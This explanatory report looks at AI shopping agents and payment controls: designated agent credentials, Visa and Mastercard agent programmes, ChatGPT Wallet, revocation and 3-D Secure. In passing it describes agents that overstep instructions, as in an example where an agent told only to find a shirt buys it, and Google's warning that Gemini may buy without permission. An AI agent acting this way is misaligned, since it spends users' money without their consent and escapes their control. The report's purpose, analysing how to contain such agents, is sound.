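# Requiring AI agents to pay with designated credentials, or letting them use ordinary cards and accounts

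## How online payments work and where AI agents come in

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for someone, and those tasks now include shopping. A person asks for a kettle at $60 or less, and the agent finds one, orders it and pays. Card networks have begun to offer designated credentials, which are payment credentials that a bank or network issues for use by one identified agent and marks as such. An agent can also pay with an ordinary instrument, meaning any means of payment without that mark, such as the person's own card, a prepaid card, a bank transfer or a normal account.

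The difference matters to anyone who wants to stop a harmful agent from spending, whether the agent has malfunctioned and keeps placing orders or a criminal has set it up to do so. A network can switch off a designated credential in moments, but the agent stops spending only if it has no other way to pay. One possible response is a designation mandate, a legal duty that agents pay only with designated credentials. Whether such a duty could work depends largely on how card payments work, especially on what each company along the way can see.

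### One $60 purchase

An online card payment involves five parties. The cardholder buys something from the merchant. The issuer, the bank or firm that gave the cardholder the card, approves each payment. The acquirer, the merchant's bank, collects the money on the merchant's behalf. The network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the issuer and the acquirer and sets the rules. The American bank Chase, in its guide for merchants, counts a sixth party, the payment processor, which handles the technical work between the merchant and the banks, though it matters little here.

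Suppose a cardholder named Ana buys the $60 kettle herself. She types her card number, expiry date and security code into the merchant's checkout page and submits the order. The merchant sends its bank an authorisation request, which is a request to approve a $60 payment from this card. The merchant's bank passes the request to the network, which uses the first digits of the card number to route it to the right issuer. The issuer checks that the card is active, that Ana has enough money or credit, and that the payment does not look like fraud. It then approves or declines the payment, and its response returns by the same route, usually within a few seconds.

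At this point the issuer has put a hold on Ana's $60, but no money has changed hands, as the payment processor Worldpay explains. The banks later reconcile their payments and pay each other, a stage called clearing and settlement. According to the U.S. Treasury's *How CAS Works*, which describes the system that takes card payments for federal agencies, the funds arrive the next day. The merchant receives a little less than $60 because the issuer and the network both take fees.

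The authorisation request is the most important step for stopping an agent's purchase. If the issuer or the network refuses it, the sale normally fails. After approval, the remedies are a cancellation, a refund or a dispute, and the goods may already have shipped.

The issuer makes this decision with little information. According to Increase, a payments company, an authorisation request must include the card number, the expiry date and the amount, and everything else is optional or depends on the circumstances. In practice the issuer usually also receives the merchant's name and line of business, and a code for how the buyer presented the card. It does not normally learn what the buyer is buying. None of this shows whether a person or software filled in the form.

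### Card numbers, tokens and two kinds of check

The opening digits of a card number identify the issuer, and most of the rest identify the customer's account. Ana's number is the same in every shop. This is convenient for her, but it also makes card theft a problem, because anyone who has the number, the expiry date and the security code can at least attempt a payment.

A token is a substitute card number that works only within set limits, such as one shop, one phone or one amount. The network or issuer can cancel it without replacing the card. The network keeps the record linking the token to the real card and looks up the card when a payment comes in, so a token stolen from a shop's database is of little use elsewhere. Tokens existed before shopping agents, and most have nothing to do with AI. Mastercard (2025) presented its tokens for agents as an extension of those already used for contactless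 phone payments and for cards that shops keep on file. A token becomes a designated credential when someone records that it belongs to a particular agent and passes that information along with the payment.

A financial firm must check a customer's identity before it opens an account, a process often called know-your-customer or KYC. The firm typically collects a name, an address, a date of birth and an identity document or number, and checks them against an independent record. Ana's issuer did this when she applied for the card and did not repeat it for the kettle purchase. The checks establish whose account it is, but not who or what is using it at a given time.

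Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, a talk written for Nordic merchants, points out that agents have no money or liabilities of their own, so each one acts for a real person or company, whose account pays. However, Birch argues that if an agent's authority traces back to a shell company, even a genuine agent credential does not identify a real person or business behind the agent.

3-D Secure is the card industry's system for checking that the cardholder approved an online purchase. When a merchant uses it, the checkout sends the issuer details of the purchase and the buyer's device, usually before the authorisation request. The issuer may accept those details without Ana noticing anything, or it may ask her to confirm the purchase in her banking app or with a one-time code. European rules require strong proof of the customer's identity for many online payments, while merchants in the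 United States mostly decide for themselves whether to run the check. The result can also affect who bears the cost of a disputed purchase. If Ana taps "approve" in her app, the issuer has good evidence that she agreed to pay $60, but no evidence about who filled in the checkout page.

### The same kettle, bought by an agent

Suppose Ana has an agent buy the kettle, and consider first the case where the agent holds a designated credential. Before the agent shops, the company that runs it, called the agent provider, registers it with the network. Ana adds her card to the agent's app, and the network creates a token tied to both her card and that agent. She sets limits on what the agent may buy. When the agent finds the kettle, it submits the token in place of her card number. The request takes the usual route, the network looks up Ana's card, and the issuer receives a request for $60 along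 with notice that an agent is making the purchase.

Mastercard set out roughly that arrangement when it launched Agent Pay, its programme for agents, in April 2025. Agents must register and pass verification before they can pay, and consumers, issuers and merchants should all be able to recognise the resulting transactions. This comes from a launch announcement, which is better evidence of the design than of what every shop's systems now show. Birch also sees a limit in the design itself. A merchant has to know which agent is ordering, for whom, and whether that person gave the instruction. Registration with a network identifies the agent fairly well, but in Birch's view it does not by itself give the merchant portable, legally recognised proof of who the person is or that they gave the instruction.

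In the second case, Ana gives the agent her card details. The agent opens the merchant's website in a browser, puts the kettle in the basket and types her card number into the checkout page. If 3-D Secure asks for confirmation, Ana gives it. The merchant sends the same kind of authorisation request as when Ana shopped for herself, with the same card number and amount, $60, so the purchase looks to her issuer like one she made herself.

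| Party | Agent pays with a designated credential | Agent types in Ana's own card |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | The purchase, identifiable as the agent's | The purchase, listed like any other on her statement |
| Agent provider | The order and the token | The order, if the agent runs on the provider's systems |
| Merchant | An order from a registered agent, where its systems read the mark | A completed order form, perhaps with signs of automation |
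| Merchant's bank | A token, with the agent's mark if the merchant's systems pass it on | A card number |
| Network | The token, the card behind it and the agent it belongs to | A card number |
| Issuer | Ana's account, the $60 and the agent's involvement | Ana's account and the $60 |

The merchant's position in the right-hand column is the least settled. Websites can often detect that software is driving a browser, but this doesn't tell them whose software it is, and most agents currently don't disclose that. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, reported figures from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud. Between July and September 2026, 97.7% of the sessions that Arkose classed as legitimate AI agents on its customers' sites included no verified disclosure of identity. Some of those agents may have given a name that nobody could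 verify. Still, undeclared agents, which browse or pay without identifying themselves, seem to be the norm even among honest agents, so a merchant cannot treat a lack of identification as a sign of bad intent.

Some payments fall between designated credentials and ordinary cards. *How AI Assistants Are Spending Real Money* (Konrad, 2026) reports that about 200 agents, including Meta's Muse, Instinct and xAI's Grok, use Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe. Many shops do not accept Link. For those, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripeのデジタルウォレット「Link」、MetaのAI「Muse」の代理決済に対応* (2026), Link issues Muse a virtual card, which is a card number with no physical card, and the user approves each purchase in the chat. The agent never holds the user's own card details. Stripe knows that it issued the number for an agent's purchase, but the merchant may see only a card number in a form.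 Such a credential therefore counts as designated only to the extent that information identifying it as an agent's is passed along with the payment.

### How much agents buy

Agents still make a small share of purchases. They accounted for less than 1% of transactions over Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). Americans spent $15.6 billion online that Cyber Monday, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), and 1% of that would be $156 million. The much larger figures often quoted measure other things. For example, Adobe also found that AI traffic to shopping sites had risen 91% in a year, but that figure counts visits, including those by people who ask a chatbot about kettles and then buy one themselves.

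Purchases by AI agents have grown very fast from a tiny base. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts only orders that an agent itself placed with merchants whose payments Forter screens for fraud. It found 197 times as many of these orders over the five days to Cyber Monday as in the 2025 peak season, though that multiple probably reflects the small number in 2025 as much as the number now. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for purchases that people made directly.

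The route those orders took has changed as well. Some agents check out through a commerce protocol, a standard connection through which the shop's system hands the checkout directly to the agent. Others use the shop's own pages, as a human visitor would. Forter found that 15% of agent orders went through shops' own pages in the week of September 7, 2026, and 80% in the week of November 23. By then, Muse, which Meta introduced in September and which works through shops' pages, was placing more than half of all agent orders on the network. These figures describe the checkout route, not the credential. Muse can use Link's virtual cards, so the 80% is not the share of agents typing in people's own cards. But most agent orders on this network now arrive by the route that gives merchants the least information.

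### What a block requires

If a government or card network decides that a particular agent must stop spending, it needs a company in the payment chain to refuse the agent's payments, and it must tell that company which ones to refuse.

The first of these is not new, since issuers refuse ordinary cards every day. Worldpay lists some of the responses a merchant may get: the card has expired, the account number is invalid, or the issuer wants the merchant to keep the card, usually because someone has reported it lost or stolen. Ana's issuer could refuse her card whether she or the agent was using it. Banks can also freeze accounts. Designation mainly helps issuers and banks know what to block, and adds very little to their power to block it.

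A single user like Ana knows which card she gave the agent and can call her bank to cancel it. She would then be without that card until a new one arrived. If she had given the agent a token instead, cancelling the token would have stopped the agent from charging the card and left the card working.

An agent that pays with ordinary cards is harder to stop when it has many users. Birch cites Meta's statement that 10 million people in the United States downloaded Muse in its first 40 days, though certainly not all of them have let it buy anything. If an agent had a few million paying users, all of whom had typed in their own cards, a network that wanted to stop it would have no list of those cards. Even with a list, the network would have to either refuse cards that people also use for groceries or let the agent carry on. With designated credentials, the network could look up every token registered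 to that agent and refuse only those tokens.

Other records can provide some of the same information. The agent provider may know which cards its users have stored, and a wallet company such as Stripe knows which virtual cards it has issued. A provider that is willing to help could stop its agent from buying without anyone having to block the credentials. Blocking payments therefore matters most where the provider refuses, cannot act in time or is out of legal reach, or where there is no provider because someone runs the agent on their own computer. In those cases it is also least safe to assume that anyone registered the agent.

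## How designated credentials work and what revoking them stops

Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's system for agent payments, is a good example of what a network can switch off, because Visa has published the steps developers must follow. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents had begun completing live purchases on participating merchants' websites in Europe, after earlier tests at controlled storefronts. *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in late October Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double in the coming months. Visa's product page still describes the system as under development and warns that it may not be available in every market. The steps below describe the design, and some purchases may not go through all of them.

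### From registration to payment

Before Ana's agent can buy her $60 kettle with a Visa credential, the agent's provider has to join Visa's system. According to Visa's setup guide for developers, a provider that connects directly needs a Token Requestor ID, a number identifying the company that asks for tokens. It also needs an entry in Visa's registry of agents, which lets Visa check the agent's digital signature each time the agent asks for payment details. The provider first builds and tests its connection with dummy data, and Visa must approve each stage before the provider can use live cards.

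Some providers join through another company, which Visa calls an agent enabler. The enabler holds the Token Requestor ID and makes requests for several providers. To sign up a provider, the enabler must submit its legal name, website, city, country and contact email. It must also submit either a business number, such as a tax ID, or details of the provider's relationship with a merchant's bank. A street address and a named contact person are optional. This information should be enough to point investigators to a company, but it is less than a bank would normally require from a new customer. Visa's other onboarding checks may go further. A tax ID does not resolve Birch's worry about shell companies, because a shell company can have one.

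Ana then enrols her card. She enters its details, her issuer verifies that she is the cardholder, and she sets up a passkey, a cryptographic key on her phone that she unlocks with her face, her fingerprint or a PIN. The card can be credit, debit or prepaid, as long as it supports the kind of token Visa uses. Visa issues a token for the card. Only this agent can use the token, and only for purchases on Ana's behalf.

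Before it can pay, the agent also needs an instruction that Ana has authenticated and a credential for this purchase. Ana gives the instruction by choosing the kettle and approving the purchase with her passkey. The provider sends the instruction to Visa in encrypted form, so Visa has its own record of what she approved, and she can change or cancel it later. To get the credential, the agent sends a request naming the shop and the $60 price. Visa checks the agent's signature, compares the request with Ana's instruction and, if they match, releases payment details for that shop and amount.

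The agent can send these details to the shop through a direct connection between their systems, or type them into the guest checkout, the form for customers without an account. The shop then sends its bank an ordinary authorisation request. When the request reaches Visa, it is compared with the agent's earlier request for a credential. If the agent had asked for $60 at the kettle shop, but the authorisation request was for $600 or came from an electronics shop, Visa could refuse the payment.

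This last comparison is a better safeguard against a faulty or dishonest agent than the earlier one, because the information comes from the merchant's bank, not the agent. However, Visa has to know that both requests refer to the same shop. The agent may identify the shop by its website, while the authorisation request uses the bank's identifier for the merchant, which might belong to a parent company. Visa says that a mechanism for linking the two identifiers must be available. If the links were poor, Visa would have to refuse some legitimate purchases or accept loose matches.

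Even an exact match covers only the shop and the amount. An authorisation request doesn't normally list the goods, so an agent that bought a $60 toaster from the kettle shop would pass. Businesses that give agents company cards face the same problem. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within the card's spending limit and still make a purchase it wasn't authorised to make.

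### How the other credentials differ

Mastercard's Agent Pay is similar to Visa's design. Mastercard issues card credentials tied to a registered agent and, before the sale, records what the buyer intends to buy, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which sells merchants help with disputed payments. Merchants can also identify registered agents by the signed requests the agents send to their websites.

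The Shared Payment Token is tied to a purchase. It is part of the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard that OpenAI and Stripe built so that agents can send orders and payment details to shops' systems. The law firm FBT Gibbons describes the token as limited to one merchant and one cart total, and says that the AI model never handles the user's payment details. If Ana's agent holds a $60 token for the kettle shop, it can't use the token anywhere else. Cancelling the token after the purchase does very little, because there is nothing left on it to spend. To stop the agent from buying other things, Stripe would have to stop issuing tokens for it.

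ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, also provides a token for each purchase. It is initially available to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. The card network then supplies a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop receives the real card details.

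Under the Wallet's terms, as Chargeflow summarises them, the user's approval covers only the merchant, items, amount and delivery details she saw. If a key detail changes, the Wallet requests approval again. In principle, this is stricter than Visa's match because it includes the items, so the $60 toaster should trigger a new request. But OpenAI runs the check and also provides the agent, so the check protects Ana less well against a fault in OpenAI's own systems than against a mistake by her agent.

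| Credential | What it is tied to | How to stop further purchases with it |
|---|---|---|
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | One registered agent and one user's card; each released credential also to one merchant and amount | Cancel the instruction or the token |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | One registered agent and one user's card | Cancel the token |
| Shared Payment Token | One merchant and one cart total | Stop issuing tokens for the agent |
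| ChatGPT Wallet | One purchase that the user has approved | Refuse approval, or stop supplying tokens to the Wallet |

An agent is easier to contain if it needs fresh permission for every purchase than if it holds a lasting token that someone must remember to cancel. If Ana's agent malfunctions and tries to order 40 kettles through ChatGPT Wallet, she gets 40 approval requests and can ignore them all. Per-purchase permission doesn't help when the user is the problem, because a criminal who has set up an agent to buy things will approve each purchase.

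Approval of each purchase may also be temporary. Steele (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Approving every purchase is tedious, and much of an agent's appeal is that it can act while its user does something else. As users approve fewer purchases, protection will depend more on the limits they set in advance and on someone's ability to cancel the credential when those limits fail.

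### Visa's rules and whom they bind

According to FBT Gibbons, Visa's public rulebook has expressly covered agents' purchases since April 2026, while Mastercard's public transaction rules don't mention agents and Mastercard manages them through programmes such as Agent Pay. The current Visa provisions are in section 4.1.23, "Agentic Platform Requirements", of the October 24, 2026 edition.

Chargeflow's guide summarises that section. Before an agent stores a card or acts on an instruction, the cardholder must consent and pass an identity check. Each instruction must have an expiry date. The agent may buy only within the cardholder's criteria, and it must use the token issued for it and pass the cardholder's details to the merchant. An order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days after the processing date. Repeat orders need the cardholder's consent and continue until the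 cardholder changes or cancels them or the consent expires. Another clause makes the cardholder responsible for the provider's actions.

Rule 4.1.23.11 allows Visa to disqualify an agent provider from the programme, which is the closest thing in this section to a way of cutting off a whole company. Its usefulness depends on how quickly Visa can act. If an agent is placing thousands of bad orders, Visa needs to act within minutes, but a process with formal notice and a right to reply could take weeks. Chargeflow reports the power but gives no grounds or timetable for it. Visa might be able to suspend a provider's tokens while it decides, since it runs the service that issues them, but this is an inference from the design, not a published commitment.

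The section does not seem to bind every agent that uses a Visa card. Visa explains on its rules page that the rulebook governs the participation of its financial institution clients, the banks and similar firms that issue its cards and collect payments for merchants. It refers merchants to their agreements with their banks for additional requirements. A provider takes on obligations to Visa when it joins the programme. If Ana runs an agent on her own laptop and gives it her card number, there may be no provider, and so nobody who has promised Visa anything about how the agent will behave.

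Some lawyers describe the duty more broadly. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says that Visa requires platforms to register if they let users place orders through AI agents. Stinson's *Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti Examine Compliance Challenges in New Agentic Payments Framework* (2026) describes rules for transactions that "agentic payment providers" complete, without limiting those rules to providers that have already registered. On this reading, a company whose agent enters customers' card details may be breaking Visa's rules if it hasn't registered.

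But even if that reading is right, Visa can enforce the duty only against companies that it has some leverage over, such as a contract with the company or its bank. Chargeflow also treats purchases outside any network programme, where an agent enters card details at the checkout, much like other online card sales, and doesn't describe them as forbidden. So in practice the rules bind registered providers and the enablers that connect them. Disqualification takes away a provider's designated credentials, but its agents could still submit ordinary card numbers, and Visa would need some other way to detect those payments.

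### Who can stop an agent's spending

Companies can stop an agent's spending at several levels, from a single instruction to all purchases by a provider's agents through a network. The table is based on Visa's design, but most of it should also apply to Mastercard's.

| What to stop | Who can do it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| One instruction | The user, through the provider | Other purchases with the same token |
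| One token | The provider or the network, and probably the issuer | The card itself, and the agent's tokens for other cards |
| One user's agent | The provider, or the user if she removes every card | Agents that the user runs with other providers |
| One provider | The network, for its own tokens | The provider's tokens on other networks, and ordinary cards |
| All agent payments from one bank's cards | The issuer, where it can recognise them | Agents' payments with other banks' cards |

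Issuers can probably suspend one of Visa's agent tokens and leave the card working. They can already do this with the token behind a phone wallet, and Visa's agent tokens use the same token service. This is slightly uncertain because Visa's published steps for developers describe how providers manage tokens but not the issuer's role. Either way, an issuer can refuse an individual payment when the authorisation request arrives.

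Goodwin notes that banks may also go much further and restrict or disallow customers' use of bank-issued payment credentials for agentic payments. A bank can easily enforce such a ban against designated credentials, because they carry a mark, but it would have much more trouble with agents that type in ordinary card numbers. An outright ban would therefore mostly stop agents that had identified themselves.

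Stopping one user's agent may require canceling several tokens. If Ana has enrolled a Visa card from one bank and a Mastercard from another, no bank or card network can see both tokens. The provider can see both, so it can suspend her agent in one step and could stop the agent's other activities at the same time. Without the provider's help, the banks and networks have to find and cancel the tokens separately.

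Visa can cut off a whole provider on its own because it can identify the provider's tokens by their Token Requestor ID. This is a little harder when the provider joined through an enabler, because several providers share one ID. The enabler has to include information about its relationship with the provider in every request, which should let Visa tell that provider from the others. If that information were wrong, Visa might have to choose between cutting off the enabler's other clients and leaving the harmful agent connected.

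A provider disqualified from one network can still use the others. Visa describes its Intelligent Commerce Connect service as a single integration through which agents can pay with Visa and non-Visa cards. The service connects to other networks' systems as well as Visa's own. Visa could presumably close a provider's access to that service, but it couldn't cancel tokens that Mastercard had issued. Every network a provider uses would have to disqualify it to remove it from card payments for agents altogether.

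Revocation disrupts far more honest users at each higher level. Cancelling Ana's token inconveniences only her, while disqualifying a provider with millions of users stops all of their agents from buying, including the great majority that have done nothing wrong. A network would probably, and reasonably, hesitate to do that over a few hundred bad orders. A level in between would help, such as one covering every agent that runs a particular faulty version of the software. The provider can probably identify those agents, but nothing in Visa's published description suggests that the network can. A network that wants to act alone may therefore have to choose between cancelling tokens one at a time and cutting off the whole provider.

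### What continues after revocation

Cancelling a token leaves the underlying card active, so it stops an agent from using the card only if the agent has no other access to it. ChatGPT Wallet is well designed for this because the agent never receives the real card number and can't use the card once its tokens are cancelled.

In Visa's system, it is less clear whether the agent could reach the card number. The company that requests the token also enrols the card number, so the provider or its enabler may handle the number at that stage. The agent's access then depends on how well the company separates its card systems from the agent. Ana may also have given the agent her card number before she enrolled the card.

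Revocation also comes too late for purchases that the issuer has already approved. This is a nuisance if the purchase is a kettle, but it matters more if the purchase helps someone do harm. Suppose a fraudster's agent pays for a month of computing time and some advertising, and the network revokes its token the next day. The agent can't use that token to renew either one, but it keeps the servers for the rest of the month and the adverts can keep running. To stop them, somebody has to contact the companies that sold them.

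Goodwin says that Visa requires providers to preserve transaction-level details. An investigator could use these and the order confirmations to list what the agent had bought and from whom, but would then have to persuade each seller to cancel the service or hold the goods. A complicit provider might not hand over its records, although the network would still have the merchants' names and the amounts.

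At a guest checkout, an agent can type a Visa token into the same form as any card number, so the system can work at shops that have never built anything for agents. The shop may not realise that the number is a token or that it belongs to an agent. Revocation still works, because the network recognises its own token when the authorisation request arrives and can refuse it.

Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, warned that merchants' fraud filters may still block the Wallet's payments. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) and asks businesses to avoid blocking agents inadvertently and to make sure their payment and risk systems recognise legitimate agent purchases. An agent can fail at the checkout because its behaviour looks automated, whether it uses a designated credential or an ordinary card number, and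 the shop may be unable to tell which one it is using. A mandate that relied on shops to accept only designated credentials from agents would therefore require them to detect a difference that a guest checkout doesn't necessarily reveal.

### When a credential outlives the instruction

Revocation depends on somebody noticing a problem. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026), which *Fortune* republished in August 2026, describes a case where every credential is valid and the purchase is still wrong. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer's records show an order through the user's account, the provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All of these records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the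 task.

Luitel's explanation concerns access tokens, which are different from payment tokens. Many websites use a standard called OAuth to let a user authorise an app to act in her account without giving it her password. The website accepts an access token from the app as proof of permission. If the user gave permission weeks ago and it covers checkout, the app can still check out today, even if today's instruction was only to search. The retailer receives a valid access token and has no way to know about the restriction, which exists only in the provider's system.

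The shirt example is a fairly weak argument against designated credentials that work as designed, because Visa's design addresses much of the problem. An agent that held only a Visa token could not have bought the shirt without an instruction that the user had approved with her passkey, and "find but don't buy" would not have given it one. ChatGPT Wallet would also have needed her approval before the network supplied a token.

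It is stronger against standing instructions. Suppose that in October Ana authorises her agent to buy the kettle whenever the price falls to $60. In November her sister gives her one, and she forgets about the agent. In December the price drops, the agent asks for a credential, and Visa releases it because the request matches the instruction. Nothing has malfunctioned, but Ana no longer wants the kettle. Visa requires an expiry date, which limits how long an instruction stays in force, and a short one would have prevented this purchase. But short expiry dates are annoying for anyone who wants an agent to watch prices for six months.

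Another weakness is that the provider has to turn Ana's ordinary-language instruction into limits a computer can check, and Visa compares the purchase only with those limits. If she asked for a kettle "around $60, but not from that shop again" and the provider recorded only the price, a purchase from that shop would pass. Luitel proposes showing the user the limits for approval before the agent starts. Providers would also keep her original words so that an investigator could compare them with the limits.

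Luitel also wants the provider, the retailer and the payment service to record the same reference number for each task, and the user's limits to be checked at the checkout itself. Parts of this are under way. Luitel notes that Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for recording what a user has approved, can already produce some of the evidence. EMVCo, a standards body owned jointly by the major card networks, is developing a framework that would let participants in a card payment see information about what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). If issuers received that information with the authorisation request, they could refuse a purchase that broke the user's limits without revoking anything.

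Even if Ana cancels every designated credential, the agent can still buy the shirt through a shop account where she has saved her card. It signs in or presents its access token, and the shop charges the saved card without using an agent payment token. To stop such purchases, she would have to withdraw the agent's access at that shop and at every other shop where she gave it the same permission.

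## How agents pay with a person's own card or bank account

A shop account with a saved card is the simplest alternative to a designated credential. The shop stores Ana's card number, or a token that stands in for it, and links it to her account. If Ana is already signed in, an agent working in her browser only has to press the buy button.

When an agent pays with a person's own card or bank account, the payment network has no agent credential to revoke, and the shop can refuse the order only if it recognises that an agent is using that person's account.

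### What current agents pay with

Consumer agents differ a lot in which credential they use and whether a person must confirm the purchase. Meta's Muse, which uses its own browser on a virtual computer in Meta's cloud, is fairly cautious. Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that the agent will check with the user before it buys anything. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that each purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method.

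More than 1 million businesses accept Link. Stripe says Muse pays them with whichever payment method the customer has saved in Link, which can be her ordinary card. At other shops, Muse uses one of Link's single-use virtual cards. It can also pay through Shop Pay, the e-commerce company Shopify's wallet, with details the customer has stored there. Cancelling the virtual cards alone would therefore not stop Muse from spending. Stripe and Shopify could each block Muse from its own wallet, since Muse has access through agreements with both companies.

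These routes don't always work. PYMNTS's *Meta's Muse Can't Order a Pizza Without Help* describes a test at the launch in September 2026 in which Muse struggled with all three basic errands. One checkout failed even after the testers had shared login details and connected apps one by one. Some shops also keep agents out. Albu (2026) reported in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* that Amazon blocks Muse from its site. Amazon has also gone to court over a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity.

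Chrome's auto browse feature lets Google's Gemini model click and type in the user's own browser. *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says that the agent has access to every site where the user is signed in and, with her permission, can sign in to others with her saved passwords. This gives it access to any card she has saved on those sites. Google has a separate checkout feature, available at selected American shops, in which an agent pays with the method the user has chosen in Google Pay.

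9to5Google (2026) reported that when Google's auto browse launched in January 2026, users had to press the buy button themselves. Google's help page says only that Gemini "may" ask the user to take over to complete a financial transaction, and warns that Gemini could mistakenly make a purchase without the user's permission. Google also tells users that they are responsible for what the agent does, including unexpected purchases.

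OpenClaw is agent software that people run on their own computers. By default it opens a separate browser, which the user can keep free of her personal logins. She can instead connect it to the Chrome window where she is already signed in, which OpenClaw's developers describe as higher-risk. Chrome asks her to approve the connection, but her approval covers the whole session, not each purchase. According to OpenClaw's *Browser control risks*, the model can access any account already logged in within the browser it controls. If she ran OpenClaw with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, there might be no company that could see what the agent was doing or switch it off.

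Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* bars the browser agent from making purchases, carrying out other financial transactions and handling card data, even if the user gives permission. A ban is the most direct way for a provider to prevent harmful spending. But this one covers a single product, and users who want an agent to shop for them can choose a different one.

User confirmation is a weaker control than it sounds. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's executives acknowledged that people who have to approve every small action may start to approve by reflex. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that Muse therefore interrupts the user only for actions that are hard to undo. Even an attentive user can miss a mistake. GeekRadar points out that an order for the wrong shoe size looks plausible when the price is right.

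### What the issuer sees

The user's approval also may not reach her bank. When Ana taps "Allow" in Muse, her approval goes to Meta and Stripe. When she lets an agent use her shop account, the shop sends her bank an ordinary authorisation request with her stored card number or token, the $60 amount and usually a code showing that the card was on file. That token belongs to the shop, not the agent, so it isn't a designated credential.

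The codes that shops attach to payments don't help much either. According to FBT Gibbons, card networks divide these payments into two classes. In a cardholder-initiated payment, the customer takes part at the time of purchase. In a merchant-initiated payment, such as a monthly subscription, the merchant charges a stored card later under an earlier agreement, and the request includes a reference number linking it to the original payment.

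If an agent waits three weeks for the kettle to drop to $60, its payment fits neither class. Ana isn't there when the agent buys, so the payment isn't really cardholder-initiated. It can't be merchant-initiated if the agent picks a shop that Ana has never used, because there is no original payment to refer to. A shop that sees a signed-in customer press "buy" will presumably still label the payment cardholder-initiated, so Ana's issuer will receive a message implying that she was present.

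The issuer can still compare the payment with Ana's past spending. This works well for catching card thieves, who tend to buy unusual things in unusual places, but less well for detecting Ana's own agent, which may use her usual shops and send the goods to her home. The size of an order is not a reliable sign that an agent is paying. Forter's figures show agents placing larger orders than people do, and Meta has said that Muse purchases average over $200, according to Birch, but plenty of people spend that much online.

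### When 3-D Secure stops an agent

If the shop uses 3-D Secure, the issuer receives much more information. According to FBT Gibbons, it can receive up to 150 pieces, including the browser's configuration, the location of the IP address, and signals from the device and the buyer's behaviour.

An agent that runs in a data centre is likely to look suspicious to the card issuer because it uses the data centre's internet address and produces no screen touches or typing rhythm to measure. The issuer then asks for a passcode or a fingerprint. An agent working alone can't receive a text message or provide a fingerprint, so the payment times out. FBT Gibbons calls this a structural failure but gives no figures for how often it happens, and issuers differ in how strictly they set their systems.

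However, many agents have a user who can step in. Muse's user can open a view of its browser and take over, and Gemini can hand a task back to its user. If Ana is expecting the kettle and her banking app asks her to confirm a $60 payment to the kettle shop, she will approve it and the payment will go through. 3-D Secure has worked as intended, because the cardholder approved the purchase.

An agent in Ana's browser may not trigger a request, because it uses her home internet address and her issuer may have seen the device many times. The agent's clicks might look odd, but buying with a saved card involves very little typing, so there is less behaviour to judge.

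Some payments also skip the identity check. In the EU and the UK, the customer's bank must normally verify two of three things: something she knows, something she has and something she is. *AI Powered Payment Agents*, a note by the law firm Ashurst, points out that agents could benefit from existing exceptions, including those for payments to businesses on the customer's trusted list and payments that a merchant initiates under an earlier mandate. Ana would have to prove her identity when she set up the mandate, but not for each later payment. American shops can choose not to run this check.

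The check therefore helps most when a criminal's agent has Ana's stolen card number, because the request goes to Ana's phone. It also helps if her own agent malfunctions and she reads the request before approving it. It does very little against a criminal who uses a card in their own name.

Stricter checks would catch more agents, but they would also block legitimate purchases. FBT Gibbons warns that issuers will decline a growing number of these purchases if they always ask for proof when they detect automation. The firm suggests that issuers consider other procedures for agents they recognise. One lets a merchant or payment platform request authentication while the cardholder is away, if it can link the request to an earlier approval. Another is an exemption for virtual cards and cards held by third-party agents, though the industry wrote it for corporate purchasing rather than personal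 shopping.

If issuers made payments easier for recognised agents and stayed strict with the rest, providers that run agents in data centres would have a good reason to register them. Providers would have much less reason to register an agent that runs in the user's own browser, because its payments may already go through.

### Bank transfers

A bank transfer moves money from Ana's account to the seller's without using a card network. In the EU and the UK, an agent could make one through open banking, a system that lets licensed companies connect to the bank accounts of customers who consent. The agent would prepare the transfer, and a company licensed to initiate payments would send it to Ana's bank, which would normally ask her to approve it.

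Ashurst says it is unsettled whether an agent's provider would need such a licence itself. If it did, the regulator would know which company was responsible and could withdraw the licence. If the provider instead worked through another company that had a licence, Ana's bank would know which company that was but might not know that an agent was involved. Cutting off the licensed company would also stop payments from ordinary apps that relied on it. Visa faces a similar problem when several providers share an enabler.

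EU payment law lets a bank deny a licensed company access to an account, without waiting for the regulator, if the bank has good evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access. This rule would cover an agent that sent transfers without Ana's consent, but it would be harder to apply to one that made harmful purchases with her approval.

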